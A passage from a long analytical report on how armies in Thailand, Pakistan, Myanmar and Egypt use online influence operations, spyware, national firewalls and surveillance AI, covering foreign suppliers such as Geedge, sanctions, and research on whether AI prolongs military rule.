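The targets also included people in or close to the government, such as Anutin, the interior minister, and Thaksin, whose daughter was prime minister. Anutin complained publicly that a report accused him of exploiting the monarchy for political gain. The army replied that people had misread the document and that it portrayed him favorably.

At a parliamentary hearing that May, the army, ISOC and the police denied running such operations. The army's spokesman, Major General Winthai Suvaree, said staff had put a list of public figures under the wrong heading. He said the army didn't pay influencers or give them orders, but shared information with those willing to help, which he called "mind-to-mind communication". He also dated the leaked documents to 2021, but some of them carry dates in August and October 2024.

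*JUICYJAM* (2025), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, used the leak to investigate one especially successful account, "Ms. Juk Khlong Sam", which was presented as belonging to a middle-aged businesswoman. Since 2020 the account had been publishing protesters' names, schools, family businesses and identity documents, and urging followers to report them to the police. It had almost 110,000 followers on X, most of them apparently real. It shared both video filmed from inside police lines and Facebook posts that only a target's friends could see.

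Five of her posts appeared in the leaked slides, with the account's name cut off. Citizen Lab couldn't authenticate the slides but found them highly plausible. It attributed the account to the armed forces, the police or both, with the police more likely, and said the only plausible explanation for the slides was that the Cyber Team ran the account. That seems too strong, because an outsider could have produced the same posts with material from officials, though even then officials would share responsibility for the harm.

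On 30 October 2025 the Administrative Court ruled that army documents on information operations were genuine and rejected the army's claim that they were fakes. It still dismissed the case, brought by a television host and two writers and activists, because they couldn't link the army to the accounts that had attacked them, Prachatai English reported. Around the same time, the National Human Rights Commission found that security agencies kept a watchlist of dissidents and ran operations against them.

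On 11 June 2026 the Court of Appeal held ISOC liable for online smears against Senator Angkhana Neelapaijit and Anchana, the director of Duay Jai, the group the United Nations had cited. The court awarded them a total of 210,000 baht (about 6,450 US dollars), according to Prachatai English. The prime minister's office has to pay because ISOC has no separate legal identity. ISOC said it was preparing an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Prachatai's Thai edition (2026).

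### Spyware, and the question of AI

Citizen Lab and two partner groups reported in 2022 that someone had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against at least 30 critics of the Thai government. The victims included Piyarat Chongthep, who led a group of volunteer protest guards and later became a member of parliament.

That year, the digital economy minister told parliament that the state used surveillance software in national security and drugs cases, but he didn't name any agency that had used it on activists. The government has never confirmed buying Pegasus, and a civil court dismissed a lawsuit against NSO Group in November 2024, according to the e-mail provider Codamail. A Thai agency is by far the most likely customer, but the evidence doesn't show whether it was the army, ISOC, the police or a civilian intelligence service.

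| Operation | Who was responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 926 Twitter accounts, removed in 2020 | The army | Twitter's own attribution |
| Smears of Angkhana and Anchana | ISOC | Court of Appeal ruling, with a further appeal planned |
| Cyber Team | The armed forces and police jointly | Leaked documents; the agencies deny running such operations |
| "Ms. Juk Khlong Sam" | The armed forces, the police or both, with the police more likely | Leaked slides and material that private citizens couldn't easily get |
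| Pegasus | Not established | Infected phones and a minister's general admission |

None of these cases involves documented use of AI. Winthai said the army only tracks keywords on social media, which simple software can do. Language models could now write thousands of varied posts cheaply, but the 2020 network failed because few people followed it, and more posts wouldn't necessarily have fixed that. In public, ISOC has dealt with AI as a censor. In June 2026 it threatened to prosecute people who shared AI-altered pictures of the king and queen, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *ISOC work* (2026).

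ISOC's Data Centre might matter more than either the accounts or the spyware. Citing official documents, Puangthong told the May 2025 hearing that the centre collects travel records, vehicle registrations and civil registration data. Together, these would show where a politician had been and what cars they owned. ISOC replied that the centre doesn't store such personal information and deals with matters like terrorism, border crossings and deforestation. Without an outside inspection, we can't tell whether ISOC is building profiles of people or only has access to the registers it would need to do so.

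### The fighting with Cambodia

Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border from 24 to 28 July and again from 8 to 27 December 2025. In July the Thai army released footage of multi-rotor drones dropping bombs on Cambodian positions. During the December fighting, officials on both sides reported strikes by drones and loitering munitions, according to Grevatt and Mandal's *Thailand-Cambodia conflict*. Much of the other fighting involved artillery, rockets and Thai air strikes. Neither government has shown that any of the drones chose its own targets.

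The conflict also gave ISOC more to do at home, though this work relied much more on the public than on software. In August 2025, ISOC told its offices nationwide to prepare teams of soldiers, police, officials and local volunteers to look for illegal drones, according to The Nation's *ISOC deploys rapid response teams to counter unidentified drone threats* (2025). Near the front, the teams could jam drones or shoot them down. ISOC also monitored Cambodian migrant workers and asked employers to report suspicious activity. In December, it increased surveillance in seven border provinces and again asked people to call its hotline (The Nation's *ISOC steps up watch for spy and “Kamikaze” drones* (2025)).

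Some of the people who came under suspicion may have done nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch reported that police and soldiers arrested dozens of Cambodian men on spying charges during 2025, and that ultranationalists used social media to pick out Cambodian migrants to assault.

Supalak Ganjanakhundee, an adviser to a parliamentary committee on the military, argues in Fulcrum's *Thailand’s Post-Authoritarian Praetorianism* that the conflict made the army's role in public life legitimate again. A crisis centre led by a general took charge while the prime minister was suspended, and martial law covered all the border districts. The army spread its account of the war through broadcasters and social media, and celebrities and influencers joined in.

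He cites a poll from June 2025 in which 62.5 per cent of respondents trusted the armed forces most to handle the dispute, compared with 12 per cent who most trusted the government. The poll was taken before the July fighting, so it shows that the army was already well ahead but not how much the fighting added to its lead. The government was also unpopular and in the middle of a scandal at the time.

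The effect on the budget is clearer, though smaller than talk of a surge suggests. The government asked for 203.4 billion baht (6.1 billion US dollars) for defence in the 2027 fiscal year, about half a per cent less than the year before. Other departments faced austerity, so avoiding a real cut was a success for the military. In Fulcrum's *Thailand’s Defence Budget*, Paul Chambers, the scholar whom the authorities detained in 2025, writes that all three services have planned to buy drones and anti-drone equipment after Cambodia used drones successfully. He names no models or contracts.

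### What surveillance adds to a veto

The army's strongest influence over elected governments comes from a 2008 law, not from surveillance. The law requires the defence minister to follow the resolutions of a Defence Council on the military budget, and senior officers hold 23 of the council's 29 seats. The prime minister can overrule the council, but doing so risks a quarrel with the generals. Hun Sen himself made the recording that brought down Paetongtarn, so it didn't come from a Thai phone tap either.

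Royal insult cases need little secret information, since anyone can file a complaint and the evidence is often a public post. On 23 November 2026, an appeals court upheld opposition MP Rukchanok Srinork's conviction over a 2021 post but cut her sentence from six years to three. She denies writing the post. According to Jintamas Saksornchai (2026), in *Thai court upholds royal defamation conviction for opposition lawmaker and cuts sentence*, she would have lost her seat immediately if the court had refused bail.

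Surveillance probably helps the army and its allies most before a case reaches court. Someone with access to private posts can find remarks that ordinary complainants would never see. Publishing activists' addresses can also frighten people whom prosecutors have no case against. Citizen Lab describes protesters who were exposed online, arrested and sometimes beaten, although that sequence doesn't prove that the exposure led to the arrests or beatings. After one beating, police reportedly said that every nearby camera was broken.

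Because the army leaves government to civilians, it has to judge which politicians it can work with. Profiles may help it do so, which could explain why its files covered Anutin as well as its critics. But a file doesn't guarantee the outcome the army wants. On 2 December 2026 the Appeals Court upheld Thaksin's acquittal over his 2015 claim that palace advisers and the army had arranged the 2014 coup, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Thaksin’s 112 case and judicial flexibility* (2026).

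For now the army has little reason to move against the government. Chambers thinks Anutin gives the generals the money and equipment they want partly to protect himself from a coup. Anutin's defence minister is a retired general from the same military school class as the army commander, Pana Klaeoplodtuk. Pana's classmates have also taken many of the senior military posts, but he must retire on 30 September 2027, according to Chambers's findings in Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Monarchy, police and military* (2026). His successor may not have the same ties to the cabinet. The reformist People's Party came second in the February election, and Thitinan Pongsudhirak, in *Thailand’s Royalist Right Turn*, warns of a backlash if the economy stays weak and society stays deeply divided.

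## Who supplies the technology, and can outsiders stop the supply?

None of the four armies makes all its own surveillance equipment, so foreign companies and governments could in principle withhold some of it, and a few have tried. The best evidence on how the trade works comes from Pakistan and Myanmar, where researchers have found shipping records and one supplier's internal files.

### The Geedge files

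Those files belonged to Geedge Networks, the Chinese company that built both countries' current firewalls. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded it in 2018. It was still small in 2021, with revenue of US$18.5 million, according to Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship*. Its other foreign customers include Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and a country that the files identify only by a code.

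More than 100,000 documents leaked in 2024, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Rights groups, technical researchers and newspapers spent almost a year reading them before publishing their findings in September 2025. The documents include source code, network diagrams and licences. These internal records are better evidence than a brochure because nobody wrote them to impress a customer. They show what engineers installed and tested, but not whom the authorities arrested as a result.

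Journalists often describe Geedge's firewall as a commercial version of China's own, and Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* reports that China uses Geedge's product as one of its three known filtering systems. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, took 6.9 million website names from the leak and tested them from five locations. About 94 per cent of the blocked sites were missing from the two lists that researchers normally use to measure censorship. Many of those sites are probably obscure, but the usual tests seem to miss a lot of blocking.

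### Pakistan's firewall changes suppliers

In 2012 Pakistani campaigners asked foreign companies not to bid for a planned national web filter. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment for managing internet traffic, was among those that agreed, according to Bolo Bhi's *Resources on Filtering and Surveillance in Pakistan*. An American private equity firm bought Sandvine in 2017, and Sandvine equipment appears in shipping records for Pakistan from that year. Amnesty International found deliveries to at least three local companies that had worked for the government: Inbox Technologies, SN Skies and A Hamson.

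Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 as criticism of its work there grew, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025). A replacement from Geedge was in place by December 2023.

Geedge began by using some of Sandvine's old machines. It also reused devices from the American company Niagara Networks that copy traffic from fibre-optic cables. ELINC, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned electronics group, shipped new servers to a Pakistani firm. A Hamson, one of the companies that had received Sandvine's equipment, helped install and maintain the replacement. Pakistan could therefore change its foreign supplier without building a new system from scratch.

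The last component came from Thales, a French defence company. Geedge uses Sentinel, Thales's licence-checking program, to make its software stop working when a subscription ends. Amnesty International says Geedge's machines won't run without Sentinel, but Thales denies that the firewall depends on it. Both could be right, since the copies Geedge delivered may check for a licence even though Geedge's engineers could replace Sentinel with another program.

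### Phone interception from Germany

Pakistan's phone interception system, LIMS, came from Europe through the Gulf. Utimaco, a German company, makes the software that picks out a chosen customer's traffic. Datafusion, in the United Arab Emirates, makes the monitoring centre where officers view the results. Datafusion sold both parts to Pakistani phone and internet companies, and Amnesty International found shipments from 2014 to 2024. The buyers included the local subsidiary of Telenor, the Norwegian company that later left Myanmar.

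Datafusion was once part of Nokia Siemens Networks and later traded as Trovicor. The executives behind Nexa Technologies, a French surveillance company, then acquired it. Nexa had sold Egypt a system for monitoring internet traffic, so some of the same people have done business with two of these four states.

The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion, so the public can't tell whether Germany approved the exports or whether the paperwork named Pakistan as the destination.

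### Thirteen companies in Myanmar

According to Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), which draws on the leak, Geedge's engineers arrived in Myanmar in June 2022 for a trial at the National Cyber Security Center, which belongs to the communications ministry. They gave its staff two days of training and, over the next few months, demonstrated how to block VPNs and slow YouTube. The ministry bought licences in April 2024, and users across the country found their VPNs blocked from the end of May.

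Geedge's equipment sits in 26 data centres belonging to 13 phone and internet companies. Each company's traffic passes through it, and officials set the rules from command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw. The companies include Mytel, which an army conglomerate partly owns, and Frontiir, in which British, Norwegian and Danish development funds have invested about 40 million dollars since 2019.

Frontiir denied having Geedge hardware, which is hard to believe because the files contain a diagram of the equipment in its Yangon data centre and a later record of completed installations. The British and Danish funds said they were discussing data security with the company.

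| Company | Part in the supply | Reply to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Geedge (China) | Firewalls in Pakistan and Myanmar | None |
| AppLogic, formerly Sandvine (Canada) | Pakistan's first firewall | Was unaware of Geedge; any reused hardware was off the shelf |
| Niagara Networks (United States) | Devices that copy traffic in Pakistan | Follows export rules and doesn't control use |
| Thales (France) | Licence checks for Geedge | Geedge is a customer, but its software doesn't need the product to function |
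| Utimaco (Germany) and Datafusion (Emirates) | LIMS | Answered early questions but not letters setting out the findings |
| Investcom, for ATOM (Myanmar) | Hosts Geedge equipment | ATOM doesn't conduct unlawful mass surveillance; won't confirm or deny third-party systems |
| Frontiir (Myanmar) | Hosts Geedge equipment | Denied having it |
| Mytel, MPT and Nine Communications (Myanmar) | Host Geedge equipment | None |

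Jago News 24 reports Niagara's reply, and AppLogic gave Amnesty International a similar one. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025) records Thales's replies and notes that Geedge did not respond. The Centre also lists the Myanmar operators that did not respond.

### Is this mainly a Chinese export?

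| System | Egypt | Pakistan | Myanmar | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | Canada | Canada until 2023, then China with American and French components | China | Not established |
| Interception in networks | France | Germany, through the Emirates | Israel; China for location tracking | Not established |
| Spyware and phone extraction | Italy | European companies, buyer not established | Sweden, Canada, Israel and the United States, reportedly | Israel, buyer not established |
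| Street cameras | United States; China, reportedly | China | China | Not established |
| Military drones | China, Turkey, own production | China, Turkey, own production | China, Russia, own production | Israel, own production |

China is the leading supplier of street cameras and, since 2023, of firewalls, but it supplies a much smaller share of interception technology and spyware. In Pakistan, the army and the ISI themselves use a German and Emirati system, while a civilian regulator runs the Chinese one.

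Even Myanmar, the best case for the claim, has bought elsewhere. Human Rights Myanmar names MSAB of Sweden, Magnet Forensics of Canada and Cellebrite of Israel among the reported suppliers of phone-hacking and forensic tools. It also says that Indian companies with experience of India's national identity system reportedly helped collect biometric data. Much of the Western equipment seems to date from before the 2021 coup. Human Rights Myanmar's *Impact of digital surveillance on civic space in Myanmar* (2025) says that the military has also acquired spyware from China, Russia and Iran.

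*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 surveillance AI deals announced between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215, so the largest exporter accounts for only about 15 per cent of the total. The researchers started with a list from the Carnegie Endowment, then searched surveillance companies' websites and press coverage of them. Software flagged possible deals and people checked them.

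Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than established democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after allowing for distance and the size of the economy. American exports show no such tilt, and these countries were no more likely than established democracies to buy other advanced technologies, such as robots, from China. Even so, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 purchases, only 2.2 of them from China.

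These governments also bought more from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on which other factors the calculation included. The result of the simplest calculation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The economists found no similar pattern for American sales.

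They also found that only one of the 21 non-democracies that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI than most during unrest went on to become a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

The study describes its subject as face recognition, but its examples include Bosch's security system for a bridge and Israeli software that helped Brazilian police seize drug money. Its count gives a deal for one building the same weight as a deal for a whole city, and leaves out companies that don't publicize their deals. The count is a reasonable guide to who sells surveillance products to whom, but a weak guide to how much equipment an army has.

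*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), by the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, tests whether Chinese sales change what governments do. According to a Stanford summary, CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, the study covers 153 Huawei projects between 2000 and 2017. It compares each country that received Huawei technology with countries that didn't but had followed a similar path until then. Digital repression grew in autocracies with Huawei projects, but the study found no effect in democracies. It doesn't compare Huawei with Western suppliers, so a dictator might have done the same with German equipment.

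### What buyers need after the sale

Buyers still depend on suppliers after delivery, most of all for firewalls. Geedge's offer to Myanmar included three years of free support, with monthly updates, express delivery of spare parts and visits by technicians. After that the ministry is supposed to pay for a package that includes two Geedge engineers working in the country. If the free support began when the ministry bought the licences, it ends in spring 2027. Without updates the firewall would keep blocking listed websites, but it would probably miss more and more VPNs as their makers changed them.

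Remote access could give a supplier more direct control. According to Global Voices, the research group InterSecLab found that Geedge's employees in China manage customers' systems remotely, and that the company shares data about those customers' internet users with students at a Chinese state laboratory. In Myanmar, however, Justice For Myanmar thinks the network that controls the firewall is probably cut off from the internet, in which case Geedge would need a private line or engineers on site to manage it.

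The ministry also depends on the phone companies. In April 2024, Mytel's engineers tried to fix a fault by removing some of the firewall's links without telling anyone, and the authorities lost control of Mytel's traffic. Officials had to go to Mytel's offices to resolve the problem with its technicians.

Credit can also tie a buyer to a seller. A Chinese state bank lent Pakistan about 125 million dollars for Islamabad's Safe City. But lending doesn't seem to explain why countries generally buy surveillance AI from China, because Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid weren't especially likely to buy it.

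Geedge is not known to have cut off a government, but other suppliers have done so. In 2020 Sandvine cancelled a contract in Belarus and stopped updates after the authorities used its equipment to block websites during protests. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after reports that Unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian calls on its servers. The unit had reportedly moved the calls elsewhere by then. A company can switch off a cloud service at once, but a machine in a ministry's own building may run for years.

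Governments have more leverage than companies, but they may use it to help the army, as China did when it limited the supply of drone parts to Myanmar's resistance.

### Sanctions and export controls

In February 2024 the United States put Sandvine on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying a listed firm without a licence. It cited Sandvine's sales to Egypt, where the government had used the company's products to block news and target activists. Eight months later, after Sandvine had left several dozen countries and promised to concentrate on democracies, the United States removed it from the list. The pressure worked because Sandvine relied on American suppliers and customers. Sandvine had left Pakistan the year before the listing, so the listing can't fully explain that withdrawal, although Global Voices links it to American sanctions.

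The same list has had much less effect on Chinese camera makers. Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua have been on it since 2019 and still sell to governments around the world, because it restricts what they can buy from American companies, not what they can sell. The United States sanctioned another Chinese exporter, CEIEC, in 2020 for helping Venezuela's government. Justice For Myanmar reports that CEIEC also supplied the junta-run communications ministry with a system for tracking phones.

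Sanctions on banks can make payment harder. A 2023 draft contract for Myanmar's firewall routed the sale through the state-owned Myanma Foreign Trade Bank. The United States sanctioned that bank in June 2023, and the firewall began working less than a year later. The sanctions may have raised the project's cost or delayed it, but they didn't stop it.

Export controls apply before the sale, when an exporter has to apply for a licence. The main international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that coordinate controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China, Pakistan and the Emirates aren't members. The list covers some equipment for monitoring internet traffic and some spyware, but mostly leaves out ordinary cameras, servers and databases. Human Rights Myanmar complains that governments often fail to classify AI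 software as dual-use. Software exports are also hard to police because an update can reach the buyer over the internet without passing through customs.

European Union rules adopted in 2021 are meant to close part of the gap. They let governments require a licence even for unlisted surveillance products if the exporter knows, or an official warns it, that the buyer may use them for repression. Interception systems are hard to assess because European phone companies must install them too. Whether their use amounts to lawful policing or repression depends mostly on the courts in the buyer's country, which a licensing officer in Germany has to judge from a distance. Sales through a third country make that harder.

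### When companies leave

Telenor ran one of Myanmar's largest mobile networks when the army took power in 2021. That summer it announced it would sell the network, and it later said the military was pressing it to switch on interception equipment in breach of European sanctions. The network became ATOM, a joint venture between a Lebanese group and Shwe Byain Phyu, a Burmese conglomerate with business links to the military. ATOM has since installed Geedge's equipment in Yangon and Mandalay. The Qatari company Ooredoo completed the sale of its Myanmar network to Nine Communications in 2024.

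Even before it left Myanmar, Telenor gave the junta data on 1,300 customers or blocked their phones, according to Justice For Myanmar, which cites documents obtained by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. The group links Telenor's data to the arrests of two well-known democracy activists, Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw, whom the junta executed in 2022. Telenor has said that refusing would have put its employees in danger.

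Telenor therefore had no harmless choice. If it had stayed, it would have kept handing over customers' data one request at a time, but the sale gave the whole network and its records to owners closer to the military. Deleting old call records before the sale might have protected more people, but it would probably have violated Telenor's licence and exposed its staff to arrest. Two Japanese companies, KDDI and Sumitomo, have tried to stay on a smaller scale, announcing in April 2025 that they would limit their support for MPT, the state operator.

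Sandvine's exit from Pakistan had different effects because the company sold equipment and didn't own a network full of customer records. The government had to find a new supplier and pay for a new system, but Pakistan's internet didn't become freer for long. Policies against selling to such governments are also unusual. Of 23 American companies in the data of Beraja and colleagues, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had published such restrictions.

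### Lawsuits

Victims rarely win in court against suppliers, partly because the company or the government holds the proof. A Thai court dismissed a case against NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. In 2021 French judges charged executives of Nexa and its predecessor, Amesys, with complicity in torture over sales to Egypt and Libya, but an appeals court later cancelled the charges over Egypt. Lawyers for Telenor's former customers in Myanmar said in late 2025 that they planned to sue the company in Norway.

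A large company has a better chance in court. Meta sued NSO Group in California for hacking WhatsApp users, and in 2025 a jury awarded it $168 million. The judge cut that to about $4 million but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. Such a ban could also protect users in Thailand or Pakistan, but it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company with no American business.

### Doing without foreign suppliers

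These states can make some of the technology themselves, such as Egypt's face-matching app, Pakistan's armed drones and perhaps PSMS. Free face recognition software has been available online for years. Local companies also keep imported equipment running. Fulcrum names two in Myanmar, Fisca Security & Communication and Naung Yoe Technologies, that import, install and maintain Chinese cameras.

Language models may be the hardest product to withhold. Developers of open-weight models publish their trained models for download, so a security service can run one on its own computers. The developer can't see how the service uses the model or switch it off. Export controls on advanced chips would limit how much text the service could process, but a small unit reading intercepted messages wouldn't need many chips.

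A national firewall is much harder to copy, because it has to handle a whole country's traffic and keep up with new VPNs. Outsiders may be able to weaken it without cutting off the supply. Ablove and colleagues say their analysis of Geedge's leaked code can help developers of tools for getting around censorship. Geedge can fix the weaknesses they find, but only for customers who still receive its updates.

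## Does AI make military rule last longer?

Military regimes have usually been the shortest-lived kind of autocracy. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, put their average life at about nine years, compared with 15 for personal dictatorships and 23 for single-party regimes. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, a later study by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About 13 per cent of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. At a steady risk of 13 per cent a year, a military regime would last just under eight years on average. The average for all autocracies was about 14 years.

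Both studies use Geddes's narrow definition of a military regime, which counts a general who rules alone as a personal dictator. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) describes another data set with a looser definition, which counts any dictator who has ever worn a uniform. That data set contains 1,737 years of military rule across all countries, compared with 575 under the narrow definition. By the looser definition, the Egyptian regime that began with the Free Officers lasted 59 years.

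### Why juntas give up power

Unlike a ruling party's officials, military officers have a career to return to when they leave government. Geddes compares their position to a game called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple prefer different places for an evening out but would both rather go together than alone. One faction of officers may want to govern and another to return to barracks, but both fear a split more than not getting their way, because a divided army may end up fighting itself. When a failing economy or a wave of protest persuades enough officers to leave, the rest usually go with them, and they all keep their ranks and weapons.

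Strongmen resist giving up power more than juntas do because they have more reason to fear exile, prison or assassination. According to Geddes and colleagues, insurgents, popular uprisings and foreign invasions remove strongmen more often than they remove juntas, and democracy seldom follows a strongman's fall.

Civilian support also matters. Regimes whose military founders later created a party lasted on average three times as long as military regimes without one. The party may not account for the whole gap, since a junta that falls in its second year has little time to found one.

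### Does the pattern hold behind elections?

Most of this research concerns armies that governed openly, but all four of these armies now operate alongside elected parliaments. Elischer asks whether regimes that began in coups and then held elections are just as fragile, but doesn't claim to know. Of the 11 he lists since 1990, only Gambia's army lost its political influence, though several of the regimes were young when he compiled the list. The list also includes Pakistan after the 1999 coup, where the army kept its influence after Musharraf fell in 2008.

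*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) dates the end of Musharraf's regime to 2008 and treats Myanmar as having had a single regime since 1988. By that count, Myanmar's army had ruled for more than three decades before it bought its present firewall or began using PSMS on the roads.

The question is whether AI helps a particular group of officers keep control of the government in Egypt and Myanmar, and whether it helps the army keep its veto in Pakistan and Thailand.

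Neither Sisi nor Min Aung Hlaing has yet lasted long enough to need a special explanation. If military regimes have a 13 per cent risk of falling each year, about one in six would survive 13 years, as Sisi's has, and more than four in ten would survive nearly six years, as Min Aung Hlaing's has. If Sisi is really a personal dictator, his 13 years are slightly below the average for that type.

### How AI could help

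The simplest argument that AI makes military rule last longer is that it reduces the labour needed for surveillance. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. The same ratio in Myanmar would require almost 800,000 spies, about six times the army's estimated strength. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of watching people on this scale. It gives China's Social Credit System as an example, but not a strong one, because much of that system consists of ordinary blacklists and company records.

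A ruler who needs fewer people to watch the population also has fewer people whose loyalty he must secure. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* counts this among AI's main advantages for autocrats. Informers may sell what they know, and policemen may warn their relatives. Regular army officers also generally dislike repressing civilians and fear that their men will refuse to shoot. Egypt's army arguably abandoned Mubarak in 2011 because it faced the choice of whether to order soldiers to fire on protesters. If AI helps the police arrest organisers before a crowd forms, the generals can avoid having to give conscripts that order.

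AI could also make repression more selective. Shooting into a crowd gives the relatives and neighbours of the dead a reason to join the opposition, while arresting 50 organisers at home angers fewer people. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) summarises a game theory model of this kind of early intervention by the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu. In the model, a government expects new technology to help its opponents organise, so it invests more in stopping them beforehand, and the model predicts that this preventive repression will increase as the technology improves. The model explains why a government would want such tools, but it contains no data on whether governments that have them last longer.

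### Digital repression and survival

Frantz and colleagues do have such data, for dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They combined six expert ratings into an index of digital repression. Two ratings cover internet filtering and shutdowns. The other four cover the censorship, monitoring and shutdown of social media, and the promotion of state-controlled alternatives to it. None measures AI, and a government with little technical skill can score highly by repeatedly switching off the internet, as Eritrea and Tajikistan do.

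When a dictatorship's score on the index rose by one point, which is a large change, the chance of at least one anti-government protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 per cent. This comparison follows each regime over time, so lasting differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Zimbabwe can't explain the result. The researchers also adjusted for population, the leader's time in office and the government's technical capacity. Dictatorships that increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing, so digital methods were not replacing violence.

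The evidence on survival is much weaker. The sample included 41 regime collapses, a risk of 3.7 per cent a year. When Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with one another, a score one point higher went with a risk about 1.3 percentage points (roughly a third) lower, but this result lost statistical significance under two other standard methods. When they followed each regime over time, the effect was close to zero.

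The second comparison, over time, is the better test of cause and effect. North Korea has the highest score and has survived, but it would probably have survived with a lower one. The comparison over time removes this problem, but it includes only 41 collapses, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

| Outcome in Frantz and colleagues' study | Baseline | Change with one more point of digital repression |
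|---|---|---|
| At least one protest in a year | 58% | 4 to 6 percentage points lower |
| Regime collapse in a year, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | About 1.3 points lower, but not under every method |
| Regime collapse in a year, following each regime over time | 3.7% | Close to zero |

Some governments with high scores on the index have also fallen. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest average score, and protesters overthrew it in January 2011. Mubarak's government in Egypt scored higher than Sisi's did up to 2017, and it fell a month after Tunisia's. Since the data end, three more high-scoring governments have collapsed: Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024.

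The same three researchers brought the result on protest to a wider audience in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Democracy Digest excerpted. The result is sound, but a government can have fewer protests without lasting any longer if most of the protests it prevents would never have threatened it.

### Police AI and protest in China

The best evidence on AI itself comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police contracts for face recognition with news-based records of unrest in Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. It found that police bought more face recognition in the three months after unrest. This makes the effect of the purchases hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also have the most unrest.

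The economists addressed this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot control. Some conditions make people more likely to protest on a day when protests are already happening elsewhere in China. The economists used a statistical program to select the most useful predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. They then tested whether weather that favoured protest led to fewer protests in places where the police already had more AI.

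Favourable weather raised unrest less where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a standard increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. Where police had bought both more AI and more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI and that more of the new recruits worked at desks, which supports the argument about labour.

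Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't close to random. A police chief who buys face recognition may also recruit more informers or get better at keeping protests out of the news, and either would make his prefecture look calmer. The economists ruled out several such explanations, including local politicians' ambitions for promotion, but not all.

The study also provides no direct evidence about regime survival, because the Communist Party governed every prefecture throughout. It measures protests that a change in the weather can cause or prevent, which are probably small. Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

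### Selective killing in Syria

Syria's civil war provides evidence that online surveillance can make state violence more selective. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, compared the government's killings in each area with the internet access it allowed there. She argues that the government can watch people who are online and learn whom to target. When it cuts off access, its opponents find it harder to organise, but it also loses information and kills more indiscriminately.

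An earlier stage of the research found that about one killing in four targeted a particular person in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with no access (Gohdes, 2014). Most killings were indiscriminate even in provinces with full access. Gohdes infers surveillance from internet access, and the government may have cut the internet in places it had already decided to bomb.

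Bashar al-Assad's government lasted longer than most people predicted, with a great deal of help from Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters. In late 2024, when both allies were weakened or busy elsewhere, rebels overthrew it in less than two weeks. The government had years of intelligence on its opponents, but its own soldiers were unwilling to fight.

### What newer studies add

Research from 2025 is mostly about who buys AI and how they use it. The trade study by Beraja and colleagues linked Chinese sales to years of unrest. It also found that purchases hadn't been rising before the unrest and that other measures of the buyers' institutions got worse in the same years. AI may have helped these governments tighten control, but governments tightening control for other reasons would also buy it.

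*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* found more digital repression in autocracies after Huawei projects. According to the paper, there had previously been "virtually no quantitative evidence" on the subject. Neither study measures how long governments last. The 2020 results are still the main evidence on that question, but they cover a period that ended before most of the systems in these four countries were running.

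### From a party state to an army

China's experience may not apply to military regimes. The Communist Party has members in most workplaces and neighbourhoods, and a large civilian police force that can act on an alert. Face recognition adds to the control the Party already has through these people. An army that has just seized power may have the cameras but not the local officials, and outside the cities Myanmar's army often lacks both.

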